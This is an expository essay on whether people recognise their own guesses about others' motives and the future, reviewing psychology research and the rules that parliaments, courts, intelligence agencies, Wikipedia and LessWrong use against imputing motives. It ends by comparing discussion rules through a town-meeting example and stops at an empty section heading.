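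In Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler's "Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior" (2007), people said they had looked for biased thoughts and motives when judging themselves, but had relied more on how people generally behave when judging others. The gap persisted even when observers could read what the person they were judging had been thinking, so lack of access to other people's thoughts can't be the whole explanation. People apparently give more weight to their own introspections than to anyone else's.

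*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found the gap again in two experiments with 1,057 people in total, but its results cast doubt on this explanation. In the second experiment, people said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection when judging both themselves and others, though the difference was smaller when they judged themselves. Differences in how much people favoured introspection when judging themselves accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the size of the gap.

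Mandel and colleagues suggest that the questions themselves produce much of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others. An experimenter tells participants that, according to psychologists, people show a certain tendency, and then asks how far the average person shows it. "Quite a lot" is the polite and reasonable answer, but the description gives participants no information about whether they show the tendency themselves. In the first experiment, 74% of people put others above the middle of the scale, and 50% put themselves there. As Mandel and colleagues predicted, people's ratings of themselves also varied more than their ratings of others. This is weak support, because people know different things about themselves, so almost any theory would predict more variation. The explanation also fits Pronin's third experiment less well, because participants there judged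 a particular partner whose answers they had in front of them.

The bias blind spot is the tendency to think oneself less biased than average, and people who think so seem to be wrong. West, Meserve and Stanovich, in "Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot" (2012), found little relation between how biased people thought they were and how they did on puzzles that measure bias. People who scored higher on measures of thinking ability had slightly larger blind spots. Mandel and colleagues gave people six tasks that measure bias, and a larger blind spot went with less actual bias on only one of them. So a speaker's belief that she is fair-minded is almost no evidence, for her or her listeners, that she is.

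Knowing more about bias doesn't seem to help people much in noticing their own. *Biases in ecological research* reports that scientists thought bias much less likely in their own studies than in other people's. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among beginners. It was about the same in rich and poor countries, although scientists' knowledge of biases differed considerably between them. In a finding closer to ordinary argument, *Bias in bias recognition* reports that people see others, but not themselves, as biased by their existing beliefs.

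### Reasons that come too easily

A speaker may check whether she is guessing by asking herself what her reasons are, but people can fail to notice that they are explaining a choice they never made. In "Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task" (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% even when the count included those who said afterwards that they had suspected something.

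Participants who didn't notice that their chosen photograph had been switched for another explained a choice they hadn't made. Their explanations were as specific as those for real choices, and the participants sounded just as sure. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the photograph in their hand, such as liking the woman's earrings. The researchers named this effect choice blindness. When they then described such an experiment to these participants, 84% said they would have noticed the switch.

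Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg repeated the trick with moral opinions in "Lifting the Veil of Morality" (2012), since few people care deeply which of two strangers is prettier. Their 160 participants marked how far they agreed with various statements, some about current political issues, on a paper questionnaire built so that two of the statements meant the opposite when the person turned back to that page. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first marked on at least one of them.

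Some of these people may have noticed and been too polite to say so, and most people trust a form they have just filled in. Also, no one reversed their opinion on a subject they had argued about for weeks. But the people in both experiments had excellent evidence, since they had made the choice themselves a moment earlier, and most could still easily give reasons for the wrong answer. The resident has much poorer evidence about the owner's motive. If she asks herself why she thinks he is greedy, a reason will come to her easily, but that does not show she had it before.

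### Trying to explain

Writing out an explanation is a better check. In "The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science" (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked Yale graduate students to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the students rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it in further studies with other groups.

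People overestimated their knowledge much less when asked about procedures, film plots, or facts such as the capitals of countries. Someone who tries to name a capital finds out at once whether he knows it, but someone who pictures a zip feels he understands how it works until he tries to say what the slider does to the teeth. The resident's claims are explanations, like an account of how a zip works. She can picture shoppers driving off to the retail park, but she may not have asked herself how closing the street to cars would bring them back.

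In "Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding" (2013), Philip Fernbach and his colleagues applied the method to policies. After explaining step by step how a policy would produce its effects, people rated their understanding lower, and their opinions became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to repeat this in 2021 with 1,054 people in three preregistered studies. Their participants also rated their understanding lower after explaining, but their opinions were as extreme as before, and they favored their own side just as much.

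That result suggests that people can notice gaps in their own knowledge. Without being told they were wrong, these people tried to use knowledge they thought they had, found that some of it was missing, and said so to a stranger. But noticing a gap may not change what someone wants. The resident might realise that she can't explain how the plan would save the shops and still be just as determined to have it.

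### What people do notice

Laboratory research on simple decisions is more encouraging. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, conclude that people are often aware of their mistakes without being told, and that their confidence rises and falls with their accuracy. For example, someone who presses the wrong lift button may know it at once. Yeung and Summerfield think this awareness depends partly on the brain continuing to process the evidence after the decision.

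That mechanism may not help much with claims about motives. The person at the lift can compare the button with a clear intention, but the resident gets no further evidence about the owner's motive after she speaks, so she has nothing to compare her claim with. Yeung and Summerfield warn that researchers have concentrated on simple, discrete decisions. The experiments on heartbeats and couples found that when people judge other minds, their confidence tracks their accuracy only weakly. In *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* (Güner Gültekin and Akıncı, 2025), 414 students in Istanbul guessed their teacher's favourite songs and also overestimated how well they had done.

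The clearest evidence that people can adjust how sure they must be before giving an answer comes from memory research. In "Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy" (1996), Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith had people answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence in each answer, and then choose which answers to submit for money, with a penalty for each wrong one. People held back the answers they were least sure of, so the ones they submitted were more accurate. They held back more when the penalty was higher. Holding back answers helped much less with misleading questions, where people tended to feel sure of wrong answers.

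A penalty for wrong answers can make people more cautious, but it improves their answers only as far as they can already tell which ones are shaky. At a public meeting there is usually no penalty for guessing wrong about somebody's motive, and *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* observes that most societies reward people for sounding confident. These incentives would keep the resident's threshold high even if her sensitivity were excellent. When Waytz and colleagues paid partisans for accuracy, the partisans gave a fairer account of their opponents' motives, and they may have done so by lowering a threshold of this kind.

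### Whether training helps

Some training still reduces bias two months later. In "Debiasing Decisions" (2015), Morewedge and his colleagues had people either play a computer game or watch a video about several biases, including the bias blind spot. The game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced bias on tests by at least 32% immediately and 24% two months or more afterwards. The video reduced it by about 19% both times. The tests used new questions, but only about the biases the training had covered.

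In "Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field" (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether training transfers to a setting with no reminder of it. The training was a game about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Of 290 graduate students, some played it before working on a business case and others played it afterwards. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students who played first were less likely to choose the course that the obvious but incomplete evidence supported. This is good evidence that something carried over, but the students were solving a written problem, alone, on a subject in which they had no stake. A 2021 review by Hans Korteling and his colleagues found twelve studies that tested whether such training lasts or transfers.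 Only one found signs of transfer to a different context, and the reviewers thought there was too little evidence to show that training would substantially improve decisions in real life.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the blind spot. In the 2007 study by Pronin and Kugler, people stopped claiming to be less biased than others after they read about how much of human judgment happens outside awareness. This shows that people will change what they say about themselves in general, but not that they would doubt their next remark. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers worked, Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with a large blind spot were the least likely to learn from debiasing training and the most likely to ignore advice. The researchers compare this to addiction, in which people have to admit they have a problem before treatment can begin.

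Asking people to be fair has done little to reduce their bias. In "Considering the Opposite" (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on both sides of the question. They told some to be as objective and unbiased as possible, but these people still found the studies that agreed with them more convincing. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias. The people told to be objective presumably believed that they already were, whereas the others could follow their instruction without first noticing that they were biased.

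The forecasting course that improved volunteers' scores was similar, since it taught them to look up comparable cases rather than to sense when they were guessing. Nobody measured whether any of this training led people to hedge their own guesses in conversation.

### Feelings as warning signs

For each guideline in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, Duncan Sabien lists feelings that a person may have when about to break it. Someone about to state an inference as an observation may feel that "there's just no other explanation that fits the available data". Someone about to jump to a conclusion may feel that they have seen this before and know exactly what it is. Someone about to make a claim about another person's mind may feel that the other person's conduct is clear and "there's only one possible interpretation". Sabien also lists general signs that a conversation is going wrong, such as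 righteous indignation, words that tumble out effortlessly, and irritation with people who can't see the obvious.

The idea is attractive because the resident can observe that she is furious, even though she can't observe that her claim lacks evidence. Sabien doesn't test his signs, however, and direct tests are hard to find. To be useful, a feeling must come before a larger share of the speaker's guesses than of the things she knows. The feeling that "there's only one possible interpretation" may not meet this condition, since people also have it when there really is only one. Suppose the resident has that feeling before 6 of her 8 guesses and before 6 of the 12 things she knows. If she checked every claim that came with the feeling, she would check 12 claims and find that half were guesses. If she checked claims at random, about 40% would be guesses, so the feeling would help her only a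 little.

Feelings of this sort may also put people off checking. In "Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition" (2011), Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook gave 300 people reasoning problems and asked for a quick first answer and a rating of how right it felt. People could then reconsider for as long as they liked. Those whose first answer had felt right spent less time reconsidering and changed their answer less often. Answers felt right mainly when they had come to mind quickly. Sabien's advice is to treat this feeling as a warning, though people ordinarily take it as a sign that they can stop thinking. That may be good advice, but it goes against habit, and following it during a quarrel would take practice.

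Anger is a more promising sign. In "Judgment Under Emotional Certainty and Uncertainty" (2001), Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton compared emotions they associated with certainty, including anger and disgust, with emotions they didn't, such as worry. People feeling the first kind were also more certain about unrelated things and paid less attention to the quality of arguments. So an angry speaker has some reason to think she is surer than she should be. The finding doesn't show that angry people are wrong more often about what made them angry, or that people will remember this warning when they are angry enough to need it.

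Sabien acknowledges that any method that relies on inner signs has a weakness, because "from the inside, a blindspot doesn't feel like a blindspot". He is discussing people who attack a distorted version of an opponent's argument. He thinks most of them do so sincerely, because they remember hearing what they only inferred. People made the same mistake, on a smaller scale, with the sentence about turtles.

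### The experiment that is missing

All this evidence is indirect. It is hard to find an experiment in which people review their own statements from a real argument and say which were guesses. In the closest studies, psychologists asked people about biases in general or tested them on faces, zips and trivia questions. None compared a speaker's claims in an argument with her grounds for them.

Researchers could test whether speakers notice that they are guessing without much difficulty. They could record people arguing about a local question, pick out their claims about motives and the future along with some plain facts, and have independent judges assess what evidence each speaker had. They would then count how many guesses the speakers had hedged without prompting. Later, in private, they would show the speakers their own sentences and ask about each, "Did you know this, or were you guessing?"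 Comparing the two results would distinguish people who can't tell that they are guessing from people who can but don't say so. The judges' assessment would be the weak point, because a speaker may have evidence she never mentioned.

The results so far suggest that such a study would find speakers hedging few of their guesses during the argument. They believe that they see things as they are, they expect bias in others, and they have little to lose by sounding sure. If asked afterwards which of their claims were guesses, they would probably do better than chance, as people do at noticing gaps in their understanding when they have to explain how a zip works. They would probably do worse on claims about their opponents than on claims about the street. In the LessWrong dispute, Sabien acknowledged that he had been guessing about Worley's mind after Zack Davis pointed out the claim, but one person's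 admission is weak evidence, and Sabien had thought about the subject more than most people have.

If speakers could recognize their unverifiable claims when asked "How do you know?", asking them would repair most of the damage, even though they seldom ask themselves. If they could not do so even when reviewing their own sentences without distraction, appealing to their honesty or self-awareness would not help, and someone else would have to check their claims.

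## Existing rules against imputing motives and speculating

Speakers who can't tell that they are guessing need someone else to question or stop them, and several institutions have rules for this. The rules serve different purposes, such as keeping order in a debate, giving a defendant a fair trial or warning a president in time. Some concern what people believe about each other, but most concern only what they say.

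| Rule | What it restricts | Who enforces it | Belief or speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erskine May* (UK House of Commons) | Saying that another MP has false or hidden motives | The Speaker | Speech |
| Rule XIX (US Senate) | Attributing an unworthy motive to another senator | The presiding officer, subject to a vote | Speech |
| Rule 602 (US federal courts) | Testifying without personal knowledge | The judge | Speech |
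| Directive 203 (US intelligence agencies) | Presenting a judgment as information, or a forecast without its likelihood | Reviewers and an ombuds | Writing, and some habits of thought |
| "Assume good faith" (Wikipedia) | Presuming that another editor means harm | Other editors and administrators | Belief by its wording, speech in practice |
| "Not a crystal ball" (Wikipedia) | Putting one's own predictions into articles | Other editors | Writing |
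| Opacity of other minds (parts of the Pacific) | Talking about what others think | Social disapproval | Speech; anthropologists disagree about belief |
| Tenth guideline (LessWrong) | Describing someone's inner state without special care | Nobody, though any reader may object | Both |

### Parliaments

In the House of Commons' *Use of unparliamentary language* (2012), Robert Rogers, then Clerk of the House, explained the rules on language in *Erskine May*, the standard guide to British parliamentary practice. The expressions that normally make the Speaker intervene include "the imputation of false or unavowed motives" and charges of deliberate falsehood. The resident's remark about the car park would break this rule in the House, because the man has not avowed the motive she attributes to him. The Speaker would tell her to withdraw it. If she refused, he could send her out for the day or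 "name" her, after which the House normally votes to suspend her.

She could not defend herself by proving her accusation true, because the rule covers true accusations too. The UK Parliament's glossary entry *Unparliamentary language* describes such language as breaking "the rules of politeness". In Parallel Parliament's *Speaker's Statement* (2022), the Speaker quotes *Erskine May* on preserving "the character of parliamentary debate", and takes this to mean preventing fruitless cycles of accusation.

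The rule is about manners, so an MP can often obey it and still make the point. Rogers gives an example from 1984, when Tam Dalyell asked whether a submarine commander or the prime minister was lying. The Speaker objected to the word, so Dalyell asked which of them was telling the truth.

The rule also covers only discreditable motives. Hansard (1989) records a Speaker telling an MP that members "do not attribute dishonourable motives to each other". An MP who says that a colleague is speaking out of concern for pensioners is also claiming to know his motive, but nobody will ask her to withdraw the claim. The word "inadvertently" is also a claim about intent that MPs are not asked to withdraw. In April 2026 an MP asked the prime minister whether he accepted that he had "inadvertently misled the House of Commons". The next day another MP asked how Parliament and the public should understand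 that phrase (Lewis, 2026, *Point of Order*). Taken literally, it means that the prime minister did not intend to mislead anyone, which his critics can't know either.

Canadian Speakers have tried to separate claims that members can check from those they can't. In a ruling on openparliament.ca (2023), the Speaker said that members may argue that a statement is false, but may not suggest that a colleague made a false statement deliberately. In a debate on openparliament.ca (2024), a member gave a reason based more on knowledge than on manners, calling it a fallacy to presume to know other people's intentions "without knowing them".

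Groups get less protection than individuals. The House of Commons of Canada's *Selected Decisions of Speaker Jeanne Sauvé 1980-1984* includes an accusation much like the resident's. A member said that Liberal backbenchers were choosing to protect their personal incomes instead of voting against the cabinet's schemes, and Sauvé ruled the accusation acceptable. Rogers observes that the Speaker at Westminster does not step in when members accuse a whole party of hypocrisy. The distinction may keep quarrels less personal, but it doesn't make the claims any better supported, because a group's motives are no easier to know than one person's.

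At Westminster, an MP can accuse another of lying if the House is debating a formal motion about exactly that. In 1963 the Commons debated whether John Profumo, who had admitted making an untrue personal statement, was guilty of contempt. When a member began to accuse the home secretary as well, the Speaker stopped him because the motion was only about Profumo. In 2023, after gathering documents and testimony, the Commons Committee of Privileges concluded that Boris Johnson had deliberately misled the House about gatherings in Downing Street during the pandemic. The House does sometimes decide what a member intended, but it requires a specific charge that the accused can answer.

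Rule XIX of the U.S. Senate forbids senators to impute to one another "any conduct or motive unworthy or unbecoming a Senator". Senators adopted this wording in 1902, weeks after two of them had come to blows in the chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Rule XIX Call to Order for Disorderly Language in Senate Debate*, any senator may interrupt another and call him to order. If the presiding officer agrees that the senator broke the rule, the senator must sit down and may not speak again on the question being debated unless the Senate lets him. Until 1962, a senator called to order had to sit down before anyone had ruled on what he said. In 1950 the vice president remarked that a senator could be silenced in this way even while reciting the Lord's Prayer.

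Rule XIX applies to quotations, but does not protect the president or members of the administration. In February 2017 Elizabeth Warren read out a letter criticising Jeff Sessions, a senator whom President Trump had nominated as attorney general. Engadget's *Silenced on the Senate floor, Elizabeth Warren goes to Facebook Live* reports that Mitch McConnell, the majority leader, invoked the rule against her. Democrats complained that McConnell had ignored it when Ted Cruz accused him of lying. Sessions left the Senate within two days to join the administration, and any senator could then have read out the same letter without breaking the rule.

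The House of Lords relies more on the listener. Under its *Personally insulting and offensive speeches to be avoided* (2021), members should be ready to give "a favourable interpretation" to one another's words. Members have to keep the rule themselves because, according to the House's *Conduct in the House*, the Lord Speaker has no power to rule on order.

### Courts

Under Rule 602 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness may testify to something only if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that she has "personal knowledge of the matter". The notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge* explain that a witness to something perceptible must have had a chance to observe it and must actually have observed it. Her own account of where she was standing can be enough evidence. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge* (2014),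 on an identical state rule, describes the requirement as deeply embedded in the common law.

Under Rule 701, as reproduced by Indiana University, an ordinary witness may give an opinion only if it is "rationally based on the witness's perception" and helpful to the court. The resident could therefore testify that the man objected and probably that he looked angry. If she added that his car park was the reason, his lawyer would object that she was speculating, and the judge would probably agree. Her forecast about the shops would have to come from an expert, since Rule 602 exempts expert testimony.

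Hedges matter less in court than on LessWrong. A witness who says "I think it was a blue van" may testify if she saw the van, and the jury decides how much weight to give her. She may not testify about something she never observed, however certain she is. The court asks how she knows before it asks how sure she is, which helps when people are sure of their guesses.

Courts treat motives as knowable. Another federal rule, 803(3), lets witnesses repeat what a person said at the time about his own motive or plan, although courts usually exclude second-hand statements. A neighbour who heard the owner say, "I'm going to that meeting to save my takings," could repeat it to a jury.

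Juries often have to decide what a defendant knew or intended, and they infer it from what he did. Under Rule 704(b), an expert in a criminal trial may not give an opinion on whether the defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), border officers had found methamphetamine in Diaz's car, and she said she hadn't known it was there. An expert testified that in most cases the driver knows. The Supreme Court allowed this, by six votes to three, because an opinion about most couriers is not an opinion about Diaz. Sabien draws the same distinction. Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that jurors would take the testimony to be about her.

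The best-known statement that a state of mind is a fact comes from an English case, *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors had invited the public to lend it money, saying they meant to improve its buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop its trade. They actually wanted the money to pay pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen granted that a man's state of mind is very difficult to prove, but held that the directors had made a false statement of fact, because a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

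The court treated the directors' statement, which sounded like a prediction, as a claim about what they intended when they made it. If they had meant to buy vans and then run out of money, they would have been wrong about the future but would not have lied about their plans. A court can therefore decide whether a statement of intention was true when it was made, even though nobody could tell at that point whether the forecast was correct.

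Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, it distinguishes claims that a court could prove false from other opinions. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a sports columnist had written that anyone at a school wrestling match knew in his heart that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath about what happened there. The newspaper argued that this was opinion, but the Supreme Court held that opinions have no general exemption. The Court reasoned that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts that support it, and can do as much harm as "Jones is a liar". A court could check the columnist's claim by comparing Milkovich's statements on two occasions.

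William Brennan, dissenting, accepted the test but thought the columnist had passed it. The column set out what its author knew and made clear where he started guessing, so readers could judge the guess for themselves. In *Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf* (1993), a federal appeals court similarly held that anyone may speculate about a person's motives from the known facts of their behaviour. By that standard, the resident is safer if she cites the land register before alleging greed.

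In American law, a public official who sues for defamation must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Someone who accuses a mayor of greed without realizing it is a guess is therefore better protected than someone who realizes it and says it anyway.

### Intelligence analysis

Governments employ intelligence analysts to make claims about motives and the future, so analysts can't refuse to make them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets out how their analysts should do this in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must clearly distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgments, state any assumption that an argument depends on, and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They should also consider other plausible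 explanations and name the signs that would change their judgment.

When they write about likelihood, they must choose from a fixed set of terms.

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The scale stops at 99%, so an analyst using it can't call anything certain. In the invented example of 300 car-park owners, money was a reason for 76% of those who objected and the only reason for 37%. An analyst would report that money is likely to be one of the owner's reasons and unlikely to be his only one.

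The fixed terms address a problem that Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). An estimate in 1951 had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65–35 in favour, but the colleagues who had approved the phrase gave him odds ranging from 20–80 to 80–20. *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of how 240 analysts and 63 policy officers interpreted such phrases. They largely agreed about "likely" and "probable", but not about "we believe" or "might". The policy officers consistently took the phrases to mean lower odds than the analysts did.

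Kent also recognised that some questions about intentions have no answer yet. Either the Soviets had decided whether to attack and the analysts had poor information about it, or they hadn't decided and nobody could know. Kent thought that in both cases the analysts should judge how likely an attack was and convey that judgment exactly.

The directive also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the basis for that estimate. Someone who has examined a fair coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%, but someone who says "50%" because she knows nothing about a question has little basis for the figure. Analysts may not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. The 2007 version required confidence levels without defining them, and agencies used them inconsistently.

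Of the rules here, only the analysts' standards oblige people to guess, because they forbid avoiding difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. The standards also require analysts to be aware of their own assumptions, but reviewers can only compare the finished reports with the standards, while an ombuds hears complaints about bias or political pressure. An analyst who never seriously considered an alternative could still write a report that labels every judgment clearly.

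### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has separate rules for claims about motives and claims about the future. Under "Assume good faith", the rule on motives, editors should presume that others are not deliberately trying to harm the encyclopedia, even when their edits do harm. The presumption ends when there is obvious evidence against it, such as repeated vandalism. Editors should criticise what somebody did and not call it malicious without specific evidence. Administrators can block people who persist in making unsupported accusations.

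The rule's wording is about belief, but others can enforce it only when an editor says something, because they can't check what he assumes. He can privately think that a colleague works for the company whose article she keeps improving, but to say so in public he needs evidence, such as edits that follow the company's press releases.

The guideline lets editors guess about motives but asks them to start with a generous guess, on the ground that most people who edit Wikipedia want to help. If that is right, an editor who knows nothing else about a stranger will usually be right to assume the same of them. Sabien defends a similar presumption in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, where he writes that misunderstandings and forgivable slips far outnumber real bad faith. He recommends giving people two extra chances, since those who are not arguing honestly will usually show it. He gives no figures,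 and such cases would be hard to count.

A Wikipedia editor who tells an opponent to assume good faith implicitly accuses the opponent of not doing so, which is itself a claim about that person's mind. For this reason, Wikipedia cautions editors against invoking its "Assume good faith" guideline too aggressively.

"Wikipedia is not a crystal ball" is part of a policy, which editors treat as more binding than a guideline. The rule bars unverifiable speculation, including editors' own forecasts. Articles may cover future events that are almost certain to happen, such as the next scheduled presidential election, and may report published predictions with a citation. An editor couldn't write that a town's shops will close, but could write that a named retail analyst expects them to. Readers can then check that the analyst made the prediction, though they can't yet check whether it is correct.

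Editors thus have a default assumption about what a colleague wants but none about what will happen. One reason may be that they must decide now how to treat each other, but can wait to see what happens before writing about it.

### Societies that treat other minds as opaque

In many Pacific societies, people say that it is impossible or extremely difficult to know what others think or feel. The anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey called this doctrine "the opacity of other minds" in a 2008 issue of *Anthropological Quarterly* that they edited. The Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, whom Robbins had studied, say that they cannot see into another person's heart, where they locate thought and feeling.

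The doctrine affects how adults talk to children. Bambi Schieffelin, who worked with the Kaluli of Papua New Guinea, and Elinor Ochs, who worked in Samoa, found that adults there, unlike many American parents, seldom put an infant's supposed thoughts into words. When a small child said something unclear, Samoan adults tended to ask the child to repeat it instead of suggesting what the child meant. No official enforces such customs, so they depend on people's disapproval.

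Anthropologists disagree about whether people in these societies refrain from guessing or only from guessing aloud. Complete abstinence is hard to believe, because people who trade, marry and quarrel with each other have to anticipate what others will do, and a custom against saying something suggests that people are tempted to say it. Rupert Stasch, writing in the same issue about the Korowai of Indonesian Papua, argued that their statements about unknowable minds are largely about authority, since someone who announces what another person thinks claims a right to speak for him. Alessandro Duranti, who studied Samoan political meetings, found that speakers talked more about an act's consequences and who was responsible for it than about what the person had intended.

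Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble (2013) told more than 300 Samoan children a story like the one about the moved violin and asked where the owner would look. Children in Western countries usually answer correctly by about age five, but most Samoan children did so only from about eight. Children may learn to reason about beliefs more slowly where adults rarely discuss them. Some of these children may instead have understood the story but found the question odd, because it asked them to guess at someone's thoughts, which their elders avoid doing.

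Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) worked with villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where custom discourages talk of other people's thoughts. The villagers judged accidental harms more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, unlike North Americans, who gave more weight to intentions. After the researchers prompted them to think about thoughts, the villagers judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents. This supports a middle position, that the custom changes what people pay attention to without removing their ability to guess what others think.

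If the resident had grown up with such a custom, she might have talked only about how the closure would affect the shops and how the owner's objection would harm the town, though she might still have suspected him of greed.

### LessWrong

Sabien's tenth guideline asks people to hold themselves to "the absolute highest standard" when "directly modeling or assessing" other people's inner states, values and thought processes. Modelling happens in the mind and assessing can too, so the guideline covers belief as well as speech, but his practical advice is all about speech. He wants a speaker who thinks she knows someone's mind better than he does to do three things:

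1. Admit openly that she is making a claim about his mind and that this is somewhat rude. He can then be upset without appearing to prove her point.
2. Give her reasons, including quotations, so that others can follow them and disagree.
3. Say what would change her mind, and make it a fair test that he could pass.

He illustrates this by rewriting "You're obviously crazy" in stages, ending with an apology and an offer to test the claim. The resident's accusation might become: "I know it's rude to say this in front of everyone, but I suspect the car park matters more to you than you've told us. You asked about compensation three times and never mentioned the disabled bays. If you would still object after the council compensated you in full, I'd take it back." The man might still be offended, but he could now answer the accusation.

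Sabien's guidelines describe what usually improves a discussion and are not meant to work like rules of order. He thinks somebody who departs from one should have a reason and be willing to give it. Readers may ask a writer to comply, for example by saying "Please stop making assertions about the contents of my mind", and Sabien wants the writer to take this as a friendly request. He drew up the list by choosing thirteen writers he admired and looking for what they did unusually often. This shows at most that good arguers behave this way, not that the behaviour makes them argue well. One reader objected that the list wasn't a consensus and that Sabien had blocked some of those who disagreed with him from commenting on his posts. Others wanted the list, or something like it, displayed prominently on the site.

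Rob Bensinger, one of the thirteen, published his own list soon afterwards, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). He asks people to flag their inferences as inferences, and to distinguish what someone literally said, what they think the speaker meant, and what they infer about the speaker as a result. At the town meeting, the owner literally said that the closure would shut out older customers. He presumably meant that the council should reject it. The resident inferred that he was protecting his takings. Bensinger's list has no separate rule about other people's minds. He used nouns such as "goodwill" and "experience-owning" for his headings, partly so that readers would consider the ideas rather than obey them as commands.

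Zack Davis criticised both lists in *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* (2023). He argued that physics explains why one motor wastes more fuel than another, but no physicist would list the features every motor should have. Similarly, the basics of good argument are principles about evidence, which explain why a given guideline helps in a given setting. He thought most of the advice was sensible, but objected that the lists mixed advice that follows from those principles with matters of taste and politeness. He singled out Bensinger's preference for forgiveness over punishment, because he couldn't see why a harsher forum would reach more wrong answers.

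The same complaint applies to the tenth guideline, and Sabien partly concedes it when he calls this guideline the least concerned with clear thinking and the most concerned with social dynamics. Giving reasons for an accusation and naming a test for it help people find out whether it is true. Apologising for the accusation helps only if it keeps the accused calm enough to answer, which is Sabien's argument for apologising.

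One commenter replied to Davis that engineers did improve water wheels by applying physics, but that they could measure how well a wheel worked. There is no agreed measure of how well a discussion works, so it is harder to show that one set of guidelines is better than another.

Davis also warned that cooperative manners might let through mistakes that an opponent would have caught. Courts rely on the opposing side to catch them. When a witness starts guessing at a defendant's motives, the defence lawyer objects, because he has been listening for such guesses and his client gains if the objection succeeds.

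## Choosing a discussion rule

A rule about guesses has to work for people who don't know that they are guessing. If the resident thought her remark about the car park was a plain observation, telling her to be careful with guesses would not have changed it. A group can forbid claims about motives and the future, require speakers to hedge them, let any listener ask what a claim is based on, or have the speaker turn the claim into a question or a recorded bet.

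### One sentence under four rules

The resident said, "You only object because you own the car park, and without this plan the shops will be dead in two years." For each rule, the table gives a version of that sentence and shows who has to notice the guess before the rule can have any effect.

| Rule | What the resident says | Who has to notice the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the claim | "You own the car park and you object to the closure. Four of our forty shops closed last year." | The speaker, or a chairman who stops her |
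| Require a hedge | "I think you object mainly because you own the car park, and I expect most of the shops to close within two years without this plan." | The speaker |
| Let any listener ask for grounds | Her original sentence. Then, when a neighbour asks how she knows: "The land register says he owns it. His reasons are my guess. Four shops closed last year." | Any listener |
| Replace it with a question or a bet | "Would you still object if the council made up your lost takings? And I'll put £7 against your £3 that, if the council rejects the plan, at least 20 of the 40 shopfronts will be empty in two years." | The speaker, or a listener who proposes the bet |

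A ban has the most serious drawbacks. The council has to decide partly on what will happen to the shops, and under a ban it would hear only about last year's closures. A ban also would not stop the accusation. She could still say "You own the car park and you object to the closure", which states only facts, and everyone in the hall would understand what she meant. A ban makes most sense where keeping order matters more than hearing every relevant claim.

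Requiring a hedge adds two words to a forecast and still lets the council hear it. But the resident will add those words only when she notices that she is guessing or someone reminds her.

A question works well for the claim about the owner's motive, because he is there to answer it. Epley's *Be Mindwise* describes an American unit in Afghanistan that spent about $2 million on billboards and banners advertising a phone number for reporting Taliban fighters. Few people called. The officers supposed that civilians didn't know the number or didn't want to inform. When the officers finally asked them, they learned that the Taliban shut down the phone masts before coming into town. The civilians had no reason to hide this, but the owner may have a reason to hide his interest. So it is better to ask him what he would do if the council compensated him than to ask whether he is greedy, because his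 answer would commit him to something the council could test.

A bet suits the forecast because someone can count the shopfronts. If the resident risks £7 to win £3, they are treating the forecast as at least 70% likely. If the council adopts the plan, both sides take their money back. A neighbour who doesn't gamble can have a probability and a date written in the minutes instead, which also protects everyone from wrongly remembering later that they were right.

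### Who catches the guesses

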